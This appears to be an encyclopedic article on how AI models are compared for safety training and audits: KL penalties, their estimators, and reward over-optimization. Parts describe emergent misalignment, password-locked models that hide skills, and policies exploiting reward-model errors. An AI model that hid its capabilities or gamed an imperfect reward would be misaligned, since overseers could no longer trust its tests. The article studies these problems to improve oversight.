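# Measures of distance between AI models for safety training and audits

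## What it means for two models to be close

A distance between two AI models is a number that measures how much one differs from the other. Developers need such numbers because they usually train or edit a model that has already passed its tests, and then have to decide how far the old test results still apply. The original model, which they assume is acceptable, is the reference model, and the changed model is the tuned model.

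Two models can be close in several ways. They can have nearly the same internal numbers, give nearly the same probabilities to the same sentences, or answer a list of questions in much the same way, and any one of these can hold without the others. Many developers treat a small change to a model as safe, but the change may be small in only one of these ways.

### From weights to a policy

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), often billions of numbers that training adjusts. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It generates a response by drawing one token at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. A fixed set of weights therefore defines a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability,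 given a prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt and the action is the response.

The first stage of training, on a huge body of text, produces a model that only continues the text it is given. In Lambert's example, such a model might follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning changes this by training the model on example prompts paired with ready-made responses, adjusting the weights to make those responses more probable, token by token.

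In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own responses instead of copying examples. A scoring rule gives each response a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network, a reward model, which developers train on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. OpenAI set the early pattern with InstructGPT, using roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, then 33,000 prompts with competing responses for the reward model, then 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

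By 2026 the leading models go through many rounds of this kind, so different models serve as the "reference model" at different times. Lambert writes that in RLHF it is most often the model that supervised fine-tuning produced, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the reinforcement learning.

### A penalty during training and a test afterwards

Distances between models have two uses. One is as a regularizer, a term in the training objective that penalises distance from the reference model. The standard RLHF objective is the reward minus a coefficient times the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the probabilities the two models give to responses, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The smaller the coefficient, the further training can move the model from its starting point to increase reward. According to Lambert, most RLHF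 implementations as of 2026 include this penalty.

The KL penalty was originally meant mainly to stop a language model from training too hard against a reward model, which only approximates what people want. A model that does so can drift into repeated text, sudden switches of language, or mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but badly wrong. People later came to see the penalty as a safety measure too. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a paper on training from pairwise preferences, gives two reasons for it: the preference model may be more accurate near the reference policy's own responses, and in some situations the result must stay "close to a known safe policy". In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that researchers designed limits on KL divergence to keep optimisation stable, and that people now often interpret them as a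 guard against harmful deviation from a safe model.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares five defences, two of which penalise distance from the original model. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. For example, a model fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws may later suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. One of the two penalties uses KL divergence, and the other uses the squared distance between the two models' internal activations, the intermediate values a network computes before its output.

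Developers can also use a distance in an audit, which tests whether a model still behaves acceptably after a change. If the distance between the original and changed models is below some threshold, the developer keeps the old test results. Otherwise, the developer runs the tests again.

A distance used as a training penalty must be quick enough to compute at every step. Training also optimises against it throughout, so it will tend to find changes that increase reward while adding little to the penalised distance. An audit can use a slower computation, and training has not optimised against the distance it measures unless the developer penalised the same quantity. However, an outside auditor may have no access to the weights.

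### Five measures

The table sets out the five kinds of measure in common use.

| Measure | What it compares | Access it needs | Does it depend on a choice of inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | The probabilities the two models give to the same responses | Response probabilities from both models | Yes: on the prompts, and on which model's responses enter the average |
| Weight distance | The two sets of parameters, under a stated norm (a rule for the size of a difference) | Both sets of weights, with matching architecture | No, unless the norm weights directions by their effect on outputs |
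| Rank of the update | The number of independent directions in the change to a weight matrix | Both sets of weights, or the update itself | No |
| Representation distance | Internal activations on the same inputs | Activations from inside both models | Yes: on the inputs, and also on the layer |
| Behavioural distance | Sampled responses, or scores given to them | The ability to send prompts and read replies | Yes: on the prompts, and also on the scoring method |

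The rank row refers to the number of independent directions in a weight change, not its size. A low-rank update, as in the widely used LoRA method, is a weight change formed by multiplying two thin matrices. It has few independent directions but may be large along each of them.

The access column matters most to outsiders. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) compares models in two ways that require different access. For the KL estimate, each model writes one response to each prompt, and then every model computes the probability of every response, including those that other models wrote. For what the paper calls semantic distance, each model writes ten responses per prompt. Each response is then converted separately into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. The distance is one minus the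 average similarity over the hundred pairs that match a response from one model with a response from the other. Anyone who can send prompts can compute the semantic distance, but the KL estimate requires probabilities, which a company selling access to a model may not disclose.

As for the inputs column, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of measures that compare outputs or activations, warns against generalising from one set of inputs. Two models may agree on that set because the inputs were easy, and unfamiliar inputs tend to bring out differences. A KL divergence of 0.1 nats, for example, is measured on a particular set of prompts and may differ on others.

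Some of these quantities are not metrics, which are distances in the mathematical sense. A metric is zero exactly when the two things compared are the same. It is symmetric, so the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. KL divergence does not satisfy the last two conditions, which is why Lambert calls the phrase "KL distance" colloquial.

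A KL value is incomplete without its direction, because the two directions can give very different results. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model should refuse a certain prompt and that the only possible responses are refusal and compliance. The reference model complies 1% of the time and the tuned model 50% of the time. The divergence is 1.61 nats when averaged over the tuned model's responses (reverse KL) and 0.64 nats when averaged over the reference model's responses (forward KL). The values differ because compliance has the larger log-ratio, and it makes up half of the tuned model's responses but only 1% of the reference model's.

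Suppose the developer reached the same final model in two updates, with an intermediate model that complies 10% of the time. The reverse KL of each update, measured from the previous version, is 0.144 nats for the first and 0.511 for the second, or 0.655 in total. The reverse KL measured directly from the original model to the final one is still 1.61 nats. So a developer who compares each version only with its predecessor cannot add up the reverse KL values to get an upper bound on the total drift. Euclidean distances between weights do add up to an upper bound on the total distance.

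The semantic distance just described is above zero even between a model and itself if the model's responses to a prompt vary. Klabunde and colleagues explain that measures of representation distance usually have a looser first rule, which requires a value of zero whenever the two sets of activations are equivalent under some agreed transformation, such as a rotation. These properties limit the arithmetic one can do with the values, but they don't disqualify a measure.

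### Changed goals, changed capabilities

To judge a distance one needs an independent idea of what a serious change is. Two kinds matter here.

A model's goal has changed when its behaviour shifts consistently toward another end across unrelated prompts. This definition concerns only behaviour, so it applies whether or not a model wants anything. The prompts must be unrelated because a change limited to one kind of task, such as writing legal letters in a curter style, is a local habit. A model that steers users toward harm in conversations about cooking, money and health has a changed goal. Emergent misalignment also counts as a changed goal under this definition.

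A model can remain capable while pursuing a goal other than the intended one, and the clearest demonstrations come from simple game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent that had learned to collect a coin in a video game could still get through unfamiliar levels competently, but it no longer went for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this pattern for other kinds of learning too. Under its definition, the model still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, while its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. Both papers concern one model in a new situation, but the distinction between goals and capabilities also applies when comparing a reference model with a tuned model in the same situation.

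A capability has changed when the model's success at a task changes under the best available elicitation. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through better prompts, more computing time per answer, or further fine-tuning. The definition includes it because a score depends on the test conditions as well as the model's ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim that omits the elicitation method "really just a claim about a testing configuration". A model may also score low because it does not apply an ability it has, so *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures the use of capabilities separately from the capabilities themselves.

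*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) gives the strongest reason to insist on this. Its models show certain skills only when the prompt contains a password, so they look weak without it. Fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations often restored the hidden skills, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but somewhat less reliably. By the definition above, locking a model in this way hardly changes its capabilities, even if its ordinary test scores fall.

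Researchers have not settled how much elicitation is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the standard at the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but notes that there is no clear boundary because some further improvement is always possible. When comparing two models, the practical rule is to put the same effort into both, because otherwise the difference in scores may reflect the testers' work rather than a difference between the models.

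A distance measure can mislead in two ways. A false all-clear is a small value for a change that substantially altered the model's goals or capabilities. A false alarm is a large value for a change that made neither worse.

After a false all-clear, a developer may release a harmful model based on tests that no longer describe it. A false alarm in an audit leads to an unnecessary round of testing. In training, a false alarm hinders learning, because the penalty also falls on harmless changes. Kaczér and colleagues point out that a KL penalty does not distinguish between types of behaviour change, and in their experiments it did poorly on a harmless synthetic arithmetic task that required the model to behave quite unlike the original. Lowering the threshold for "small" reduces false all-clears but increases false alarms. How good this trade-off is depends on how well the measure separates harmful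 changes from harmless ones.

### The argument that small changes are safe

The case for relying on a small distance is seldom spelled out. Written in full, it has three premises:

1. The reference model is acceptable.
2. A small value of the measure rules out a harmful change.
3. The value was measured on the inputs that matter.

If all three hold, the tuned model is acceptable too. No distance can establish the premise about the reference model, because a copy of a dangerous model is at distance zero from it. Developers have to rely on earlier tests of the reference model or assume it is acceptable. Kaczér and colleagues "presume" that their original model is aligned. The premise about inputs applies to KL divergence, representation distance and behavioural distance. Plain weight distance and the rank of an update involve no inputs, so with those measures, the step from an acceptable reference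 model to an acceptable tuned model depends entirely on the claim that a small value rules out harm.

Springer and colleagues work through a case in which the argument has no gaps. They divide alignment into skills, such as refusing dangerous requests or giving accurate medical answers, and give each skill a distribution of prompts and ideal responses. A model's score on a skill is the average log-probability it assigns to the ideal responses. They then assume that the reference model is already perfect, meaning that its probabilities match the ideal distribution exactly. They call this assumption idealised and stronger than their main results need.

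The loss on a skill after fine-tuning is the reference model's average log-probability on ideal responses minus the tuned model's. Because the ideal responses have exactly the same distribution as the reference model's own responses, this difference is the forward KL divergence from the reference model to the tuned model. The loss therefore equals the distance between the models, so a small distance means a small loss.

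The identity holds for the KL divergence on the prompts that belong to the skill. Springer and colleagues stress that these prompts may differ considerably from the ones in the fine-tuning data. Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty averaged over the fine-tuning data.

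## KL divergence from a reference policy

KL divergence is the distance in that idealised case. When the reference model is imperfect, a small KL divergence still limits how far behaviour can move, but the limit is often weaker than it sounds and depends on which model's responses are averaged over.

### From one token to a whole response

Suppose two models have read the same text and each gives a probability to every possible next token. Write p for the first model's probabilities and q for the second's. The KL divergence is

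KL(p || q) = Σ p(token) × ln[ p(token) / q(token) ]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A single term can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only if the models agree on every token. Because p weights the terms, tokens that the first model rarely produces hardly count.

For whole responses the formula is the same, with responses in place of tokens. The sum then has infinitely many terms, and Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that nobody should expect an efficient way to compute it exactly for neural networks. The chain rule makes it manageable. Because token probabilities multiply along a response, the log-ratio for the response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. It follows that the KL divergence between whole responses equals the expected sum of the token-level divergences,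 where the first model writes the text that precedes each token. (*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) adds the condition that later tokens count as much as earlier ones, which is how RLHF normally works.)

The KL divergence over a response is the sum of its per-token terms, so a per-token value means little without the response length. Even 0.006 nats per token adds up to 6 nats over a 1,000-token response, which is enough for a drastic change from the reference policy.

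Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed this experimentally in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. They trained a model to play a teacher in a chat and set a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on its total reverse KL for the conversation. The reward happened to favour silence. Under the 20-nat limit, the model used much of its KL in the first few turns, where it began giving empty replies. Further empty replies added little KL, because the reference model also tended to continue the pattern. When the chat was made longer with the same total limit, the KL per token fell, but empty replies stayed about as frequent under the 10-nat limit and became more frequent under the 20-nat limit. They advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

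### Estimating the divergence from samples

In practice, developers estimate KL by sampling responses from the first model, computing each response's log-probability under both models, and averaging the differences. This plain log-ratio estimator is correct on average but noisy, so a small sample can give a negative estimate even though the true value cannot be negative.

The plain estimator averages −ln r, where r is the second model's probability for a sampled response (or token) divided by the first model's. In 2020, John Schulman proposed a popular correction that averages r − 1 − ln r instead. The added term, r − 1, averages zero in theory, and the corrected value is never negative. Amini and colleagues propose another method, which still samples responses but computes the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position. This takes little extra computation because the network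 already produces those probabilities.

They compared the methods on GPT-2, a small language model, before and after training it to write positive film reviews. For each of 512 prompts, they drew 4,000 responses from the tuned model. The plain estimator gave 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when it used one response per prompt. The exact-per-position method gave the same average with a standard deviation of 0.11. Schulman's estimator gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54, because of rare negative reviews. The reference model gave these reviews high probability and the tuned model gave them very little, so r was very large whenever one was sampled.

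An auditor who reports a KL value should therefore report the estimator and the number of samples with it. The choice of estimator also affected training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each of two estimators, and 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL were trained with the estimator that computes KL exactly at each position.

### The RLHF objective and its solution

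With π for the tuned policy, π_ref for the reference policy and r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, the RLHF objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π || π_ref)

where the tuned policy writes the responses. The penalty is a reverse KL with coefficient β. The best possible policy has an explicit form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective for each prompt is β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π || π*). Only the KL term depends on the tuned policy π. The KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

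The solution is thus the reference policy reweighted towards high reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, points out that a response with zero probability under the reference policy must stay at zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, conversely, if the reference policy gives every response some probability, so does the solution. Language models normally give every token some probability, so the penalty rarely rules out any response completely. The important question is therefore how much the reweighting can amplify a small probability.

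Optimizing a reward with a KL penalty can greatly amplify an action that is rare under the reference policy. Suppose the reward is 1 for some action and 0 for everything else, and the reference policy takes that action one time in a million. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the action by e^10, about 22,000, which raises its probability to 2.2%. With β = 0.05, the factor is e^20 and the probability rises to 99.8%. If the reward is wrong, its errors are amplified in the same way.

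Coefficients in this range are common. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, used values from 0.005 to 1 in experiments on mathematics and reasoning tasks. *PrAg-PO* (2026) treats 0.04, once the setting in a popular training library, as a strong penalty. In its experiments, that setting delayed training collapse but left the model clearly less accurate on mathematics. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers who want a particular divergence often adjust β during training to stay near that target.

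The coefficient β limits how far the optimal policy can diverge from the reference policy. The reference policy has no penalty, so the optimal policy's reward minus its penalty must be at least the reference policy's reward. Its penalty, β times its KL divergence, therefore cannot exceed the reward it gained. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the divergence is at most 20 nats, but it may be far lower. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy is already right half the time, the divergence is at most 0.69 nats. If the reference policy is right one time in a thousand, the divergence can be as high as 6.9 nats.

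### What a small value guarantees

The main general guarantee is Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation between two models to √(KL/2), with KL in either direction. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of responses. The average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by no more than the total variation, so √(KL/2) also limits the change in the rate of correct answers, the rate of refusals or the average harmfulness rating on that scale.

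At 0.02 nats the limit is 0.1, so a model that refused 95% of a set of prompts must still refuse at least 85% of them. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which does not constrain a score between 0 and 1. Sharper inequalities give a limit below 1 for any finite KL, but at 2 nats they still allow a change of 0.93. The film-review model was well past this point, at 6.76 nats, although its training had only made it more positive about films. A large KL does not show whether a change was harmful.

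Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, apply the inequality to forgetting, the loss of old abilities during fine-tuning. Their theorem has the looser limit √(2 KL), which is uninformative once the KL reaches 0.5 nats. They also found that models further from the original in KL tended to forget more. This pattern is useful evidence, but it does not follow from the theorem. The theorem requires the divergence on the prompts that test the old abilities, and they measured it on prompts from the new task.

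For a rare event, a different bound says much more. Sort all responses into two groups, those that contain the event and those that do not. Merging responses into groups can only lower a KL divergence. So if the event has probability a under the tuned model and b under the reference model, then

reverse KL ≥ a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln[ (1 − a)/(1 − b) ]

The two sides are equal when the tuned model shifts probability between the groups but keeps the proportions within each group the same. The right-hand side is therefore the smallest KL divergence that can produce a given shift between the groups.

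If an action has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, a trained policy can raise it to one in a hundred with a KL divergence of as little as 0.08 nats. Raising it to one half requires at least 6.2 nats, or 0.006 nats per token over a 1,000-token response. The table compares the two guarantees at several values.

| Reverse KL over the whole response (nats) | Largest change in a score between 0 and 1 (Pinsker) | Highest possible probability of an event that was one in a million |
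|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 9.5% |
| 2 | No limit | 18% |
| 6.2 | No limit | 50% |

Whether the values in the last column are acceptable depends on the action. A 1.2% chance of a rude reply may be tolerable. But a penalty that holds reverse KL to 0.1 nats still allows the probability of giving out a working recipe for a weapon to rise from one in a million to 1.2%. A service that answers a million such prompts would then give out about 12,000 recipes instead of one.

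The bound also requires a reference probability, which is hard to establish for rare events. A thousand harmless samples are consistent with a true rate of either one in a million or one in a thousand, and the same increase requires much less KL divergence if the true rate is one in a thousand.

The reference model may only approximate what the developer trusts. Cohen and colleagues consider a reference model trained to imitate trustworthy people. A small KL divergence from the imitation does not limit the divergence from the people themselves. For example, if the people never take some action but the imitation, trained on limited data, gives it a probability of one in a thousand, then a tuned model identical to the imitation has zero KL divergence from the imitation and infinite KL divergence from the people.

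### New behaviour and lost behaviour

When an action's probability rises from one in a million under the reference model to one half under the trained model, the reverse KL is 6.2 nats but the forward KL is only 0.69. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, which almost never include the action, so the action's large log-ratio gets almost no weight. Nearly all of the 0.69 nats comes from the other responses, which have become half as likely.

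Suppose the reference model refuses a prompt half the time and the tuned model never does. Reverse KL is only 0.69 nats because it averages over the tuned model's responses, none of which is a refusal. Forward KL is infinite because the tuned model assigns zero probability to refusals, which make up half of the reference model's responses.

Reverse KL therefore responds only weakly to lost behaviour, as forward KL does to new behaviour. If a model entirely drops a behaviour that the reference model showed with frequency b, the reverse KL can be as low as −ln(1 − b). For example, if the reference model added a safety warning to 5% of its replies and the new model never adds one, the reverse KL might be only 0.05 nats.

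The difference carries over to training. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the best policy when the penalty is a forward KL:

π*(y | x) = β × π_ref(y | x) / ( λ − r(x, y) )

where λ is a number, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. There is no exponential in this formula, but a response whose reward is close to λ can still gain an enormous factor. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that, once the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β, the policy puts nearly all its probability on that strategy.

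The next table shows two worked cases in which β = 0.1 and the reward is 1 for the behaviour that training favours and 0 for everything else.

| Case | Before training | After training with a reverse KL penalty | After training with a forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards a rare action; its probability | 0.0001% | 2.2% | 90% |
| Training rewards compliance; the probability of refusal | 50% | 0.005% | 4.8% |

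Under the forward penalty, the rare action becomes dominant, though about one response in 21 is still a refusal. The reverse penalty limits the rare action to 2.2% but nearly eliminates refusals. A developer worried about both changes would need both penalties, or one penalty and some other protection against the change it doesn't prevent.

Textbooks often call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a cluster of likely responses. These labels can mislead because the effect also depends on which two distributions are compared. In an example Lambert discusses, supervised fine-tuning may erode old knowledge even though it minimises a forward KL. That KL runs from the new training data to the model, so the model spreads out to cover the new data and may move probability away from what it learned before. Forward KL protects old behaviour only if the average is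 taken over the old model's responses.

Training code may also penalise a different direction of KL from the one in the stated objective. Shah and colleagues looked at two ways of applying the penalty. The first subtracts the estimated log-ratio from the reward, and the second adds the estimate to the training loss and differentiates it directly. With the plain estimator, the first method gives the true gradient of reverse KL on average. The second gives an average gradient of exactly zero, because the probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so it adds noise without restraining the model.

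If the code puts Schulman's estimator in the loss instead, it produces the gradient of a forward KL at each token, along responses the tuned model wrote. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, is usually implemented this way. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that InstructGPT used the plain estimator and that DeepSeekMath, an early GRPO model, used Schulman's. A developer may believe that a GRPO run has a reverse KL penalty when its updates have the forward direction's weakness. When a single token's probability jumps from one in a million to one half, forward KL adds a penalty of about 0.69 nats, compared with 6.2 for reverse KL.

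Shah and colleagues tested the plain estimator and Schulman's estimator, each in the reward and in the loss, on two open models trained to solve mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The plain estimator in the loss often made training unstable, and Schulman's in the reward led to partial or complete collapse. The other two combinations were stable, and the plain estimator in the reward gave better results than Schulman's in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. These tests measured ability, so they don't show how much the choice of estimator and placement matters for harmful behaviour.

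The KL estimate does not always show how far a policy has moved. In one run in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), the plain estimator fell sharply below zero, which a true KL divergence cannot do, while the policy drifted unchecked. A developer watching only for large positive values would have seen no warning.

### Total variation, chi-squared and a cap on the ratio

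Several other divergences, including total variation (discussed earlier), compare the same probabilities but penalise different changes. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the chi-squared divergence equal to half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's responses. A cap on the probability ratio is stricter still, because no response may become more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was under the reference model.

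The table applies each of them to the changes discussed above, assuming that the proportions within each group of responses stay the same.

| Measure | One in a million to one in a hundred | One in a million to one half | Refusal from one half to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.08 | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 0.69 | Infinite |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chi-squared (tuned from reference) | 50 | 125,000 | 0.5 |
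| Largest ratio, tuned to reference | 10,000 | 500,000 | 2 |

Total variation directly limits the change in any score between 0 and 1, and it never becomes infinite. It is also a true metric, so unlike with KL, the distances between successive updates can be added up to limit the total drift. Its weakness is that it understates changes in rare events. It treats a rise in probability from one in a million to one in a hundred about the same as a rise from 50% to 51%, because both are increases of about one percentage point.

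Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance works badly as a training limit. Every percentage point of probability moved counts the same, so the optimiser moves as much as the limit allows to the actions with the highest reward, however strange they are. This happens even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. The trained policy can also take actions that the reference policy would never take, whereas any finite limit on reverse KL rules those actions out.

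Chi-squared divergence penalises new behaviour much more heavily than KL, because it squares the probability ratio where KL takes its logarithm. It also limits how inaccurate a reward model can become when the policy changes. Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference model's responses. Its average error on the tuned model's responses is then at most ε × √(1 + 2D), where D is the chi-squared divergence. At D = 1.5, this limit is 2ε. KL alone gives no such limit, because even a modest KL allows an enormous ratio on a few responses, and the reward model may be badly wrong on those.

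Huang and colleagues penalise the sum of chi-squared and KL. For rewards between 0 and some maximum R, they show that the best policy can make a response more likely by a factor of roughly 1 + R/β. With KL alone, the factor can reach exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 11 and 22,000. They keep the KL term because a policy trained with only the chi-squared penalty may cut the probability of some responses to zero. The chi-squared penalty for the zero in the table's refusal column is just 0.5. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also holds that KL does not make training robust enough, and extends the theory to a family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared.

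Quantilization is a way of training a model or choosing its responses that caps how much likelier any response can become than it was under the reference model. Cohen and colleagues describe it as a close relative of KL regularisation and trace it to work by Taylor in 2016. The basic form ranks the reference model's responses by reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up, say, 1% of the reference probability, and samples from those in proportion to their reference probabilities. Each response kept then becomes 100 times likelier, and the rest have probability zero.

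If a policy can assign any output at most 100 times the probability the reference model does, no event can become more than 100 times as likely. An event with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model can therefore rise to at most one in 10,000. The expected amount of any harm, measured on a scale that starts at zero, is also at most 100 times what it was under the reference model, and nobody has to specify the harm in advance. The reverse KL under this cap can be as high as ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Limiting reverse KL to 4.6 nats without the cap would let the probability of the same one-in-a-million event rise to 38%.

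The cap restricts useful behaviour just as strictly. If the reference model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a cap of 100 limits the tuned model to one success in 10,000. The cap also does little to prevent the loss of behaviour, since the probability of refusal can fall from one half to zero without any ratio exceeding 2. The cap must apply to whole responses because per-token ratios multiply, so a limit of 1.1 per token would allow a ratio of about e^95 over 1,000 tokens.

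## KL penalties when the reward is wrong

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a policy from a reference model in the direction set by the reward. Developers use it because they expect the reward to be wrong for some outputs, and they hope that a policy close to the reference model will mostly produce outputs that are scored correctly. In experiments, this has held up to a distance that varies with the reward model and the training method. But a policy can provably exploit a wrong reward at any KL divergence above zero if the reward's errors are extreme enough.

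### True reward rises, then falls

The standard measurements of this effect, called reward over-optimization, come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens as training optimizes a policy harder against an imperfect reward model. Human ratings cost too much to collect at every step, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold reward.

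They optimised in two ways: with reinforcement learning, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold reward (measured from the starting policy's level) with these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks under the best-of-n formula, and at about 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 responses, about 10 nats.

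Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline came later. Policy size mattered much less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. The method mattered a lot, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. A safe number of nats for one method is therefore little help in choosing a limit for the other. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL, and that other changes increase KL without affecting either reward.

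They also varied the KL penalty. The gold reward depended only on the KL divergence that the policy had reached, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training early. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods' win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well as the formula did.

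Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their model, the achievable gain grows as the square root of K or ln M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL budget and M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so a thousand times more comparisons justify only about 7 more nats. They tested how the gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of ln M, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, although plain ln M fitted nearly as well in several settings. These experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy. The rule also gives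 only a ceiling on the gain, so a developer can't use it to calculate how much true reward is lost by exceeding the budget.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The first few nats were beneficial in these experiments, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that they need not be. The reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. The theorem is that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy with average reward above M and KL divergence below ε.

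To prove this, we can choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses with reward above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same. These responses then add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the ratio of their new total probability to their old one. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence tends to zero as t grows, while the gain in average reward stays at about c or more.

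For example, suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t², and set c to 10:

| Threshold t | Probability of a reward above t, before | After | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

The change in every row adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The actual increase is about 20, because rewards above t average 2t under this distribution. With an exponential tail, where the probability of a reward above t is e^(−t), the same change produces a KL divergence of close to 10 nats once t is large, and raising t further does not reduce it.

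A companion theorem shows that if the true value V is light-tailed, a policy with KL near zero has an average V at most slightly above the reference policy's. The extra reward in the table would then be almost entirely error. The policy would behave like the reference model nearly all the time and occasionally produce something the reward model scores far too highly.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that, with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL are more likely to grow together, which leaves room for V to improve. It presents training that holds KL at a fixed target as a greater concern. Once the reward is large, a policy trained this way gains most by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can stay within the KL target by letting the quality of its other responses decline.

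The result is more reassuring when X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. The optimal policy's average V then rises without limit as β falls to zero, so a developer can weaken the penalty and keep gaining.

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption and can fail even when the errors average zero at every level of true value. In one counterexample, the reward model makes large errors on middling responses and none on very good or very bad ones. Selecting for extremely high reward then picks middling responses whose errors happen to raise their reward, because these far outnumber the truly excellent ones.

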